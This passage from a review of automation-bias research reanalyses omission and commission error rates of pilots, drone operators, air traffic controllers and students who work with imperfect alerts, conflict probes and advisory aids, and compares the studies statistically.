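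Some of the published figures for omission errors also conflict. Skitka writes that 51% of participants made at least one and fewer than 30% made three or more. With an average of 1.85, those percentages would require a standard deviation of about 2.1, not the published 1.81. If 2.1 is right, the smallest significant gap rises from 0.74 errors to about 0.84, which doesn't change the conclusion much.

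### Was the co-pilot really a second checker?

The p² calculation assumes that both people check equally well. If their miss rates differ and they check independently, the chance that both miss an event is the product of the two rates. For example, if a pilot misses 37% of events and a busy co-pilot misses 67%, both would miss the same 25% of events. The experiment therefore can't show whether the co-pilots missed events because they relied on their pilots or because they were looking at the multiplication problems.

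The arithmetic made the task more realistic in one respect, since a real co-pilot rarely has only monitoring to do. But a real co-pilot can look up from a radio call when the aircraft starts to turn, and the students' worksheets had nothing to do with the flight. A third group whose co-pilots had no arithmetic would have shown how much of the problem was distraction.

The pairs also had little time to communicate. A gauge stayed in the red zone for only ten seconds, so a co-pilot who noticed it had to tell the pilot in time for the pilot to press the button. When a directive was false, the pair made a commission error as soon as the pilot pressed the button, even if the co-pilot checked the gauges and realised a moment later that the directive was wrong.

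In a real cockpit, the second pilot can stop a wrong action before it happens, or notice it afterwards and help reverse it. The student experiment measured only the first.

### When sharing the job makes each person worse

People may also check less carefully because someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in three-person groups made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. Other research found that having other people present can increase effort, particularly on familiar tasks, so it wasn't obvious beforehand which effect would be stronger.

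Suppose that working in a pair doubles each person's miss rate, from p to 2p, but their misses remain independent. Both then miss an event with probability 4p², so the pair does worse than one person alone whenever p is above 25%. For example, the pair would miss 38% of events if each person alone missed 31%, but only about 0.4% if each alone missed 3%.

The value of a second checker therefore depends on how accurate each checker is to begin with. Because the students had high error rates, loafing could cancel the benefit completely. The same amount of loafing would do less damage in a task that people rarely get wrong.

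Two careful people can also miss the same event because it is hard for everyone to notice. For example, if a lone pilot would miss three hypothetical failures 10%, 60% and 95% of the time, the average miss rate is 55%. Squaring that average predicts that two pilots would both miss a failure 30% of the time, but squaring each rate before averaging gives 42%. The pilots can miss the same failures without talking to each other or relaxing their efforts, if both watch the altitude closely and neither pays much attention to the radio frequency.

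### Professional crews

*Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a companion experiment with 48 pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft. Skitka states that the simulation used only two-person crews and that the student experiment was designed to supply the missing comparison with people working alone. Later accounts describe the pilot experiment as comparing crews with lone pilots, but Skitka's account is more reliable because it describes the design directly and explains why a second experiment was needed. Any comparison with lone pilots therefore has to use results from a different experiment, most naturally the 1998 study, and differences in the pilots or the flights could hide an effect of crew size or be mistaken for one.

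An event's importance was among the best predictors of how well the crews handled it. Averaging over all events could therefore make two pilots' errors look more dependent than they are, as with the invented failures.

The crews also received the false engine-fire message, and two crews left the engine running. If the 48 pilots formed 24 crews and all the other crews shut the engine down, 22 of 24 followed the false message (92%, 95% interval 73% to 99%).

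This event can hardly test whether a second pilot helps. When nearly everyone makes an error alone, nearly every crew will make it too, even if its two pilots judge independently. If lone pilots shut down the engine 96% of the time, two independent pilots would both favour a shutdown 92% of the time, which matches the rate for 22 crews out of 24. If every lone pilot would shut it down, every crew would as well.

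The unannounced failures are a better test. Lone pilots in the 1998 study missed about 55% of them, so crews of two pilots who checked independently should miss about 30% of similar failures. The second pilot would then prevent nearly half of the misses, but a crew that misses 30% of altitude errors still has a serious problem. Skitka's conclusion that automation bias "remains a problem" in professional crews would therefore be true whether crews missed 55% or 30%.

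The false memory of other fire signs occurred again in the crews, which is harder to reconcile with two independent checks. If each pilot had read the instruments separately, one should often have been able to correct the other. One pilot's belief in a fire may have influenced what the other remembered. Or both may have inferred the missing signs from the same message without discussing them. Interviewing the two pilots separately, before they discussed the event, would help to distinguish these explanations.

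The two crews that left the engine running knew that no other indicator had shown a fire, and they said so afterwards. This fits the idea that the shutdowns came from mistaken beliefs about what the indicators showed, but two crews are weak evidence. They may also have remembered the indicators correctly because keeping the engine running gave them more time to look at them.

### Counting what the second pilot catches

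A whole-crew error rate can't show how often the second pilot caught an error that the first had missed. If a crew corrects a wrong altitude, both pilots may have noticed it, or only one. An experiment with planted failures could separate these cases by recording where each pilot looks and giving each a silent button to press on noticing a problem. The second pilot's catch rate would be the share of problems missed by the first pilot that the second pilot noticed.

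Suppose that, in 100 encounters with a wrong altitude, the pilot flying misses it 55 times and the other pilot catches 20 of those. The crew then misses 35% of the errors, and the second pilot misses 35 of the 55 that the first pilot missed, or 64%. If both pilots were equally likely to miss an error and did so independently, the second pilot would miss 55% of those. Most of the second pilot's misses would then come from the ordinary difficulty of noticing the problem, and only a small part from dependence between the pilots.

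The same measurement would help assess proposals for single-pilot airliners. If two pilots check independently and each misses 55% of unannounced failures, removing one raises the crew's miss rate from 30% to 55%. If both always miss the same failures, the rate stays at 55%. In the example above, it would rise from 35% to 55%. An automated assistant replacing the second pilot would have to make up that difference by catching failures the remaining pilot missed. It could not do so if it used the same faulty sensor or flight plan as the automation that caused the problem.

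## How often do drone operators miss failures or accept wrong recommendations?

In the early 2000s, the US Army flew its Hunter and Shadow reconnaissance drones with teams of four. A mission commander led the team, and an external pilot handled take-off and landing. For the rest of the flight, one operator flew the aircraft and monitored its systems, while another worked the camera and looked for targets. The Army intended to have one person do both operators' jobs and control several aircraft.

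In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) simulated the combined job with 36 aviation students. All had at least a private pilot's licence, but they were not drone operators. Each mission had ten legs of about five to eight minutes. On each leg, the student steered to a building while searching the camera picture for a camouflaged bunker, then circled the building, zoomed in and reported on the tanks or helicopters beside it.

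Four gauges showed the state of the drone's systems. If a gauge's bar drifted into the red zone, the student had about 30 seconds to notice before it reset. One group of 12 had no help. Another heard spoken instructions and an alarm for each failure, and a third had an autopilot that steered. Each student flew one mission with a single drone and one with two.

| | Failures missed, one drone | Failures missed, two drones |
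|---|---|---|
| No help | 15% | 27% |
| Audible alarm | 8% | 2% |
| Autopilot | 7% | 17% |

The first row is the baseline without an aid. Controlling a second drone nearly doubled that baseline, so one measured with a single drone can't be used for an operator controlling several.

The autopilot probably helped more than the table suggests. Some failures began about five seconds after the student started to inspect a bunker, so a student who never found the bunker never faced that failure. With one drone, students with the autopilot found 92% of the bunkers and those without help found 57%. The autopilot group therefore met more failures at the busiest moments. (Students who steered by hand strayed nearly 3 km from the planned line on average, so some of the bunkers they missed may never have come into view.)

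Drone pilots can also miss failures when an alarm sounds. Wickens and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the same simulated drone, in which an alarm helped pilots detect failures during normal flight but not while they were inspecting a target. The pilots could hear the alarm, but seemed unable or unwilling to interrupt the inspection.

### Alerts that miss failures or sound for nothing

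An alert that detects failures from uncertain data can be set to sound on weak evidence, which produces false alarms, or only on strong evidence, which produces misses. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens compared the effects of false alarms and misses in two experiments with a single simulated drone. They distinguished reliance, which is assuming that all is well while the alert is silent, from compliance, which is responding when it sounds. Too much reliance leads to omission errors, and too much compliance leads to commission errors.

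The results suggested that an alert with more misses reduced reliance, and one with more false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, but the experiments had too little statistical power to establish the second effect.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, repeated part of this work and recorded where pilots looked. They recruited 39 student pilots, though the statistical tests of detection cover only 30, or seven or eight in each of four groups. One group had no alert and another had a perfect one. The other two had alerts that the researchers called 60% reliable:

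- The miss-prone alert stayed silent on three of the ten failures and gave one false alarm, so one of its eight alerts was false (13%).
- The false-alarm-prone alert stayed silent on one of the ten failures and gave three false alarms, so three of its 12 alerts were false (25%).

The researchers told these pilots that the alert would sometimes be wrong, and which kind of mistake it would make more often. Some failures occurred during simple flight, and others while the pilot was inspecting a target.

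| Alert | Missed in simple flight | Missed during inspection | Average response time during inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8% | 11.5 s |
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 4.8 s |
| Miss-prone | 0% | 42% | 14.8 s |
| False-alarm-prone | 0% | 58% | 23.3 s |

During target inspection, pilots with either imperfect alert did much worse than pilots with none. The difference between the two imperfect alerts is less certain, because the paper's p = 0.04 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07.

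### Silent failures and announced ones

The table doesn't separate failures that triggered the alert from those that didn't. In simple flight this doesn't matter, because pilots caught every failure, including any that didn't trigger the alert.

During inspection, the omission error rate depends heavily on how the misses divide between silent and announced failures. The published percentages would fit 2, 10 and 14 misses in 24 opportunities, assuming each group had eight pilots who each met three failures while inspecting targets. If one of each pilot's three failures was silent, the pilots with the miss-prone alert met eight silent failures and 16 announced ones, and missed ten in total. They could have missed all eight silent failures and two announced ones, or ten announced failures and no silent ones, so the omission error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

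The false-alarm-prone alert was silent on only one failure per pilot. If these pilots missed 14 of 24 failures, at most eight of the misses were failures the alert did not announce, so they missed at least six of the 16 or more failures that it correctly announced.

A risk analysis that counts only the times the aid is wrong would leave out these misses, which can do just as much harm. Making an alert more sensitive so that it misses less may also lead operators to miss more of what it reports.

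The eye movements help explain the long delays. When an alert sounded during inspection, pilots with the perfect or miss-prone version looked at the gauges after about four seconds. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone version took 16 seconds to look, then about another seven to respond, presumably while they checked whether the failure was real. Checking is reasonable when alerts are often false, but each failure lasted only 30 seconds, so a pilot who looked late and then checked had little time left.

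Pilots with the miss-prone alert spent 18.6% of their time in simple flight looking at the gauges, compared with 13.0% for those without an alert and 5.7% for those with a perfect one. Those with the miss-prone alert had evidently learned not to assume that all was well when it didn't go off. These measurements exclude target inspection, so they don't show whether the pilots kept checking when they were busy.

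### Separate rates for misses and false alarms

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, counted responses to silent failures and false alarms separately, in an experiment that did not simulate drone operation. Thirty-two undergraduates, eight per group, kept a symbol on target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. To detect a failure, they had to combine the positions of a bar and a needle, then compare the result with a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds.

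Each student completed 80 scored trials, half of which contained a failure. The false-alarm-prone alert sounded for all 40 failures but also on 32 of the 40 trials without one. The miss-prone alert gave no false alarms but sounded for only eight of the 40 failures. The researchers excluded one student in the miss-prone group because of unusually poor steering.

| Situation | Reported a failure, false-alarm-prone alert | Reported a failure, miss-prone alert |
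|---|---|---|
| Alert sounded, failure real | 93% | 100% |
| Alert sounded, no failure | 35% | did not occur |
| Alert silent, failure real | did not occur | 95% |
| Alert silent, no failure | 8% | 18% |

The commission error rate was therefore 35%, or about 90 errors in 256 opportunities. The omission error rate was 5%, or about 11 in 224. Both rates are less certain than they would be if the same number of responses came from more people. If responses clustered within people as strongly as commission errors did among Skitka's students, the 95% intervals would be very roughly 20% to 55% for commission errors and 0% to 20% for omission errors.

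The paper describes unaided performance with d′, a measure of how well people tell failures from normal readings. It is calculated as

d′ = z(share of failures reported) − z(share of normal trials reported as failures)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The unaided students scored 3.03. If they were equally likely to make either mistake, they missed about 6.5% of failures and reported a failure on about 6.5% of normal trials. The 5% omission rate is no higher than that baseline, while the 35% commission rate is more than five times as high.

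The miss-prone alert was silent on 72 trials, and 32 of those contained a failure, so students had good reason to check every time. Their vigilance also led them to report failures on 18% of the trials when the alert was rightly silent, and their steering suffered. Their average steering error was 182, compared with 98 in the unaided group, 131 with the perfect alert and 243 with the false-alarm-prone alert. An operator whose alert misses one failure in 1,000 would have much less reason to keep checking, so these results don't show that silent alerts are harmless.

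The 35% is also lower than the 65% of false directives that Skitka's students obeyed. This alert was wrong more often than Skitka's aid, on 40% of trials compared with 12% of events. When the alert sounded, there was a real failure only 56% of the time (40 in 72). Some students who reported a failure may also have misread the gauge instead of trusting the alert, since students sometimes reported nonexistent failures even when the alert was silent.

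### Why overall accuracy isn't enough

Drone operators increasingly have to judge plans as well as alarms, and their overall accuracy doesn't show how often they accept bad plans. Suppose software proposes 20 routes, four of them bad. An operator who accepts all 20 makes the right decision on 16, an accuracy of 80%. An operator who rejects the four bad routes and four good ones has the same accuracy. But the conditional error probability, here the share of bad routes accepted, is 100% for the first operator and 0% for the second.

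In general, if the advice is right with probability r, overall accuracy is

A = r × a + (1 − r) × b

where a is the operator's accuracy when the advice is right and b is the accuracy when it is wrong. A paper that gives only A and r leaves two unknowns in one equation. Since a can't exceed 100%, b must be at least (A − r) / (1 − r), but this says something useful only if the operator is more accurate than the advice.

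Dixon and colleagues' experiment can be used to test whether overall accuracy is enough to estimate how often people go wrong when an alert is wrong, because that rate is known. Students with the false-alarm-prone alert were right on about 82% of trials, and the alert was right on 60%. From these two figures alone, the students could have gone wrong on anywhere from 0% to 45% of the trials with a wrong alert. The actual figure was 35%. If the advice were right 90% of the time and the operator 85% of the time, the possible range would be 0% to 100%.

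One more published number can solve the problem. If operators can only accept or reject each recommendation, let T be the share they accept and x the share of wrong recommendations they accept. Accepting good advice adds equally to accuracy and to acceptance, so any difference between A and T must come from the wrong advice:

A − T = (1 − r) × (1 − 2x)

and so x = ½ × [1 − (A − T) / (1 − r)].

The students agreed with the false-alarm-prone alert on about 70% of trials. Putting in 82%, 70% and 60% gives x = 35%, as it should. The method needs precise figures, though, because if the advice is wrong only 5% of the time, an error of one percentage point in A or T changes x by ten points.

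Studies with several drones often measure both accuracy and use of the automation. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, tested how time on task and the automation's reliability affected both measures in a surveillance simulation with 131 participants. An analyst can calculate a conditional rate from such measures only if they cover the same decisions.

Overall mission performance is even less informative. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, participants supervised several simulated vehicles while software prompted them to consider new plans at one of three rates. Rapid replanning could overload them and reduce the whole system's performance. Poor performance was also associated with disagreement about when to accept the prompts. But a prompt can come at a good or bad time whatever the quality of the plan, so these results don't show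 how often operators would approve a bad plan.

### Imperfect collision avoidance aids

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 participants monitor drones with an imperfect collision avoidance aid. The experiment made misses as noticeable as false alarms, which are normally easier to notice. Compliance was higher when the aid was prone to misses, and reliance was higher when it was prone to false alarms. Trust fell by a similar amount in both cases, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown which kind of advice participants were rejecting.

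In *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025), a presentation on the same experiment, Yamani defines compliance as agreement with the automation when it gives a signal, whether or not the signal is correct. These compliance rates therefore aren't commission error rates. An operator who accepted every true alert and rejected every false one would have 50% compliance if half of the alerts were false and 100% if none were. Lower compliance with a false-alarm-prone aid could therefore mean that people distrusted it, that they were good at spotting its mistakes, or both.

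Yamani also calls the error rates in this work, around 30%, unrealistically high, and describes a follow-up with more reliable automation.

Operators with several drones may not judge each one separately. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, asked participants to monitor two drones while managing a collision avoidance aid. When one drone had low reliability, participants trusted and used a perfectly reliable one less. An operator's response to a wrong recommendation could depend on how well the other aircraft had been working. The same distrust might keep the operator from following a wrong recommendation from one drone but cause them to ignore a correct warning from another.

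## How often do air traffic controllers miss conflicts or accept bad advice?

A controller's radar shows each aircraft as a symbol with a small block of text giving its call sign, altitude and speed. To find conflicts, the controller projects the aircraft's paths forward and works out which pairs will come too close, which in these studies means within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically at the same time. For example, if two aircraft at the same altitude are flying at 480 knots on paths that cross at right angles, they will pass within 5 nautical miles of each other if the second reaches the crossing point less than about 53 seconds after the first. The controller may have to judge that gap while both are still 100 miles from the crossing point.

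*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes two computer aids that US controllers had for detecting conflicts. Conflict alert projects each aircraft's path from its present speed and heading, and warns two or three minutes before a predicted loss of separation. The conflict probe also uses flight plans and clearances, and can warn up to 20 minutes ahead. A resolution adviser also proposes a manoeuvre, such as a climb or a turn, and some versions carry it out automatically.

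Controllers can miss a conflict that a conflict probe fails to flag (an omission error) or accept an unsafe manoeuvre that an automated adviser proposes (a commission error). Researchers have learned much more about omission errors.

### The same conflict with and without a probe

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in simulated "Free Flight", a proposed system in which pilots would share responsibility for decisions that controllers normally make. When the automated conflict probe was reliable, controllers performed better and had less mental workload.

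In a second experiment, the probe failed to report one conflict near the end of a scenario. Controllers also handled the same conflict without automation, on a map that the researchers had rotated to make it harder to recognize. They were more likely to detect it without the probe.

This is one of the better baselines in the research because rotating the map preserves the distances and angles between aircraft. The two versions may still differ in difficulty, since experienced controllers can be accustomed to traffic from particular directions. The result also depends on a single conflict, which may have been unusually easy or hard to overlook.

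A risk analyst would need the number of controllers who missed the conflict in each condition and the number who missed it in both. In an invented example, 10 of 20 controllers miss a conflict with the probe (50%, 95% interval 27% to 73%) and 3 of the same 20 miss it without the probe (15%, interval 3% to 38%). The overlap between these intervals doesn't show whether the probe made a difference. If the three also missed the conflict with the probe, seven controllers did worse with the probe and none did better. A split that uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time if the probe made no difference. If fewer than six controllers had different results in the two conditions, even a completely one-sided split would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

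The experiment therefore gives good reason to think that a silent probe can make qualified controllers worse at finding a conflict, but the direction of the difference doesn't show how likely they are to miss one.

### Looking at the radar less

Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded where controllers looked. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less with the probe on than without it, which suggests that they had left part of the search for conflicts to the probe. Because this compares the same people in both conditions, differences in attentiveness between controllers can't alone explain the result.

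Controllers who look at the radar moderately less often can miss many more conflicts. If each glance has a 5% chance of revealing a conflict, a controller who glances 60 times will miss it about 5% of the time. With 40 glances, the miss rate rises to about 13%. Real glances aren't independent, but the calculation shows why controllers could feel they were still monitoring the radar and yet miss considerably more conflicts.

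Looking less is probably only part of the explanation. In the life-support experiment described earlier, many of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. A controller can likewise look at two converging aircraft without working out where they will be in ten minutes.

A conflict detection tool can also take up controllers' attention when it works properly. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, tried to explain losses of separation over Sweden in 2011 and 2012 that happened even though the tool was working as designed. They suggest that the more time controllers spend examining the tool's potential conflicts, the less they have to search for others. If so, reducing unnecessary warnings could help controllers find conflicts that the tool doesn't report.

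### Probes that miss conflicts and probes that give false alarms

*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) compared a conflict probe that missed conflicts with one that gave false alarms. Some of the simulated aircraft manoeuvred freely and were no longer the controllers' responsibility. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable probe than without one. Their performance fell significantly when the probe was imperfect, with a marginal trend towards worse performance when it missed conflicts than when it gave false alarms.

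Rein and colleagues compare imperfect aids with no aid, and they include a 2010 experiment by the same two researchers, again with certified controllers. They express each result as Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Probe | Conflicts reported | Alerts that were correct | Effect compared with no probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss-prone | 67% | 100% | d = 0.07, not significant |
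| False-alarm-prone | 100% | 75% | d = 0.49, significant |

If scores follow a normal curve, a d of 0.49 means the average controller with the false-alarm-prone probe did better than about 69% of those without a probe. The figure for the miss-prone probe is 53%, so that probe made almost no difference overall.

"No difference" could still hide a serious problem, because an overall effect size can't distinguish a probe that had little effect from one that helped with the conflicts it reported and did harm on the others. The probe reported two-thirds of the conflicts, so if the score counts all conflicts equally, the average harm on each unreported conflict would have to be about twice the average benefit on each reported one to cancel it out.

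### What kind of mistakes do real probes make?

The conflict probe US controllers used was much better than one that misses a third of all conflicts. Rein and colleagues describe an engineering test of the probe with recorded traffic from the Washington control centre. Controllers had already resolved most of the real conflicts, so the engineers shifted aircraft tracks in time to create new ones. Among about 17,000 encounters, the probe completely missed so few conflicts that the engineers counted late warnings as misses.

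The bigger complaint, which controllers generally shared, was that the probe gave too many false or unnecessary warnings. There was also concern that showing them on the main radar workstation would be distracting. At the time, the warnings appeared only at a second workstation beside it, and a controller working both workstations alone in heavy traffic was likely to look at the second rarely or never.

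Controllers who are used to a probe that almost never misses a conflict may search less for conflicts themselves than controllers in an experiment where the probe misses a third of them. Such an experiment may therefore underestimate how often controllers would overlook the first conflict that a more reliable probe misses.

It is also hard to say whether a real probe is reliable enough to help. Rein and colleagues combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies in several fields, and estimated that an aid improves performance if it is right more than 65% of the time (95% interval 39% to 72%). An earlier analysis by Wickens and Dixon put the threshold at 70%. But only two of the 12 studies, both from the same research group, found that an aid made performance worse, and without them Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a threshold.

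The probe passed or failed this test depending on which harmless encounters the analysts counted. In an invented example, a probe correctly reports 100 conflicts, gives 150 false alarms and gives no alert for 1,750 pairs of aircraft that pass safely. It is right on 1,850 of 2,000 encounters, or 93%. If all 1,750 pairs were so far apart that no controller would have worried about them, it makes little sense to count them as successes. Without them, the probe is right on 100 of 250 encounters, or 40%.

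### When the highlighter fails

In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues at the University of Western Australia gave 192 participants a conflict highlighter, a conflict resolver or both. The highlighter marked pairs of aircraft that were in conflict or would only narrowly avoid one, and left participants to resolve the conflicts. The resolver resolved conflicts automatically. Each participant experienced one automation failure.

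The abstract gives the differences between miss rates and the rate among people who had only the resolver, but not that rate itself. The differences still limit what the rates could have been, because each must be between 0% and 100%.

| Aid and failure | Difference in miss rate | Possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resolver only, which failed | – | 8% to 58% |
| Both, only the resolver failed | −8 points | 0% to 50% |
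| Both, and both failed | +15 points | 23% to 73% |
| Highlighter only, which failed | +42 points | 50% to 100% |

So at least half of the people who had only the highlighter missed the conflict it failed to mark. The published differences are consistent with four groups of 48 people. If the groups were that size, at least 24 of the 48 missed it, and the 95% interval for a rate of exactly half is 35% to 65%.

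Bowden and colleagues conclude that participants relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. This is plausible because participants had to make a decision about each highlighted pair, which left less attention for unmarked aircraft. Participants with only the resolver had no highlights to follow.

The other two differences are less certain. If each group had 48 members, a difference of eight percentage points is about four people, and 15 points is about seven. Even with the most favourable underlying rates, exact tests give p-values of about 0.12 and 0.09. Participants detected the resolver's failure 23.6 seconds sooner when a working highlighter marked the conflict, which is stronger evidence that the combination can help.

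Whether the combination reduces misses overall depends on how often both parts fail together. If the estimates are right, adding the highlighter helps if it also fails in less than about 35% of the cases where the resolver fails, since 8 × 0.65 is about equal to 15 × 0.35. Two tools that use the same faulty flight plan could easily fail together more often than that.

### Six failures instead of one

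In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) used similar aids but planted more failures. They randomly assigned 102 undergraduates to a highlighter and 102 to a resolver. Over three half-hour scenarios, the aid handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and did nothing about the other six.

This time, the share of unreported conflicts that students resolved did not differ significantly between the two aids (p = 0.14). Students with the resolver took 12.1 seconds longer to act. At 510 knots, the speed shown for one of the simulated aircraft, a plane would fly 1.7 nautical miles in that time, about a third of the required horizontal separation.

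The highlighter may have done so much worse in Bowden's experiment than in Griffiths' because Bowden's participants faced only one failure, while Griffiths' students faced one every 15 minutes on average and so had reason to start checking unmarked aircraft. The undergraduates may also have searched differently from the qualified controllers whom Metzger and Parasuraman tested.

The six failures let Griffiths and colleagues compare the same student at different times. Every three minutes, the simulation paused and students rated their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the automation from 1 to 10. When a student's workload was one point above their own average, their odds of resolving the next unreported conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who normally resolves 80% of such conflicts would then resolve about 70%.

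Students were better at detecting unreported conflicts when they trusted the aid more. The odds of resolving one rose by a factor of 1.36 for each point by which trust exceeded the student's own average. Students may have trusted the aid more when they understood its behaviour better. In an earlier experiment with the resolver, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2022) found that rising trust slowed students down, but the new experiment didn't reproduce this. It is therefore doubtful that a trust rating can predict when someone will miss the next failure.

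### Silence and unsafe advice

The resolver in these experiments could change an aircraft's altitude, but the experimenters planted only failures to act. People who missed them made omission errors, so their miss rates don't show how often a controller would approve an unsafe manoeuvre.

Bad advice should be easier to catch than a conflict the probe misses, provided the controller checks it. With 15 aircraft on the radar, there are 105 pairs that could be in conflict. The controller can dismiss many at once because of their altitudes, but still has to search the rest. If an automated adviser proposes moving one aircraft, the controller has to compare its new path with only 14 others. But the controller also has to imagine a path that the aircraft isn't yet flying, and may assume the proposal has already solved the problem. Several pilots who accepted a poor route between thunderstorms had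 considered an alternative first.

Unsafe advice can also leave less time for recovery than a missed conflict. When a conflict probe fails to report a conflict, the aircraft may still be ten minutes from losing separation, and conflict alert may still warn the controller. But if a controller accepts advice to climb an aircraft that is close to another and 1,000 feet below it, the two lose the required separation almost immediately.

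Research on advisers has mostly tested whether they help overall. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2016) tested 24 participants and concluded that an imperfect adviser was useful in both lighter and heavier traffic, provided its reliability was above the threshold at which aids start to help. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) found that both the adviser and a display of the aircraft's vertical positions helped novices and professional controllers.

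As with drone operators, an overall benefit doesn't show how often people accept bad advice. To find out, researchers would have to count how many controllers accept an unsafe manoeuvre planted in the advice, and how many choose the same manoeuvre without being advised to.

Controllers can also err by rejecting good advice. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) explored whether controllers accept automation more readily when it is adapted to them individually. This could make sound advice more useful, but it might also make an unsafe manoeuvre more convincing if it resembled what the controller would normally do. Measuring how often controllers accept sound advice can't show whether adaptation also makes them more likely to accept unsafe advice.

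### Conflicts marked as solved

A more recent simulation included a misleading signal, a failure that falls between giving no warning and giving unsafe advice. Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, tested 20 professional controllers at the French civil aviation university in Toulouse and analysed data from 17. The controllers worked for eight minutes with extensive automation, eight with ordinary tools, and eight with the automation restored but malfunctioning. Traffic averaged more than 15 aircraft, with up to three conflicts at once.

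When it worked, the conflict solver slightly changed the speeds of aircraft in conflict and marked them with a clock symbol. During the malfunction, it marked aircraft as managed but left the conflict unsolved. This false mark could be more harmful than no mark, because it gives controllers a reason to stop watching a pair of aircraft they may already have noticed. Another tool displayed incoherent information about coming conflicts.

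The experiment was designed to relate brain activity to performance, not to count how many controllers the mark misled. Its performance score is an expert's rating of the controller divided by the controller's own rating, and then by the time the controller took to answer a question on the screen. If an expert gives two controllers a 4 and they answer equally quickly, one who rates himself 2 scores twice as high as one who rates himself 4. The score therefore can't be converted into an error rate.

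The malfunction also always came last, so fatigue or practice could have affected performance in that phase. The ethics approval dates from 2017, so the tools may be considerably older than the publication. This experiment and the two Australian ones from 2025 all planted failures in tools that resolve conflicts, but none asked controllers to approve or reject an unsafe manoeuvre.

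## How far do the studies agree with one another?

The controller experiments yield few usable counts, so most of the results below come from pilots, drone operators and students. A dagger (†) marks a count calculated from a published percentage or average, sometimes using an inferred group size. Where the same people faced several failures, the interval accounts for each person's tendency to respond the same way each time. The intervals in the two drone rows don't account for this and should be somewhat wider. "Other" covers outcomes such as stalls, and responses that don't clearly fit either type of error.

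| Type | Operators | Event | Errors / opportunities | Rate | 95% interval | Rate without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Airline crews, automatic checklist | Shut down the wrong engine | 3/4† | 75% | 19–99% | 25% (1/4†) |
| Commission | Airline crews | Obeyed a false fire message | 22/24† | 92% | 73–99% | – |
| Commission | Airline pilots | Accepted a poor route | 4/10 | 40% | 12–74% | 10% (1/10) |
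| Commission | Skitka's students, alone | Obeyed false directives | 153/234† | 65% | 56–75% | – |
| Commission | Skitka's students, alone or in pairs | Obeyed false directives | 312/576† | 54% | 48–61% | – |
| Commission | Engineering students, first experiment | Accepted a first wrong diagnosis | 18/42 | 43% | 28–59% | 7% (1/14) |
| Commission | Engineering students, second experiment | Accepted a first wrong diagnosis | 9/44 | 20% | 10–35% | – |
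| Commission | Undergraduates, hard-to-read gauge | Believed false alarms | 90/256† | 35% | 20–55% | about 6.5%† |
| Omission | Airline pilots, 1998 flights | Missed unannounced failures | no count | 55% | – | – |
| Omission | Skitka's students, alone | Missed unannounced events | 95/234† | 41% | 29–52% | 3% (7/240†) |
| Omission | Skitka's students, alone or in pairs | Missed unannounced events | 178/576† | 31% | 25–37% | – |
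| Omission | Undergraduates, hard-to-read gauge | Missed failures when the alert was silent | 11/224† | 5% | 0–20% | about 6.5%† |
| Omission | Participants with a conflict highlighter | Missed an unmarked conflict | 24/48† or more | 50% or more | from 35% | – |
| Other | Commercial pilots, wrong icing information | Stalled | 64/72† | 89% | 65–99% | 30% |
| Other | Drone pilots, miss-prone alert | Missed failures while inspecting a target | 10/24† | 42% | 22–63% | 8% (2/24†) |
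| Other | Drone pilots, false-alarm-prone alert | Missed failures while inspecting a target | 14/24† | 58% | 37–78% | 8% (2/24†) |
| Other | Airbus pilots | Climbed away from a first false terrain alarm | 20/30 | 67% | 47–83% | – |

The pooled miss rates for runway obstacles and other surprises are not in the table, because most of those events involved no failed automation.

### Which differences are too large for chance?

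The commission rates range from 20% to 92%, but some of the apparent disagreement comes from small samples. The intervals for the checklist result (75%) and the route result (40%) overlap from 19% to 74%, so both experiments could have been measuring the same error rate.

Of the airline crews, 92% obeyed the fire message, while 43% of the engineering students in the first life-support experiment accepted a wrong diagnosis. This gap is too large to attribute to chance, since it would occur less than once in a thousand pairs of experiments if both groups had the same underlying rate.

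The two life-support experiments also differ, although Manzey's laboratory ran both. In each, students met the aid's first wrong diagnosis after a run of correct ones. In one experiment 43% followed it, and in the other 20% did, a difference that would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. Since rates can differ by a factor of two within one laboratory, close agreement among studies of stalls, fires and flight plans would be surprising.

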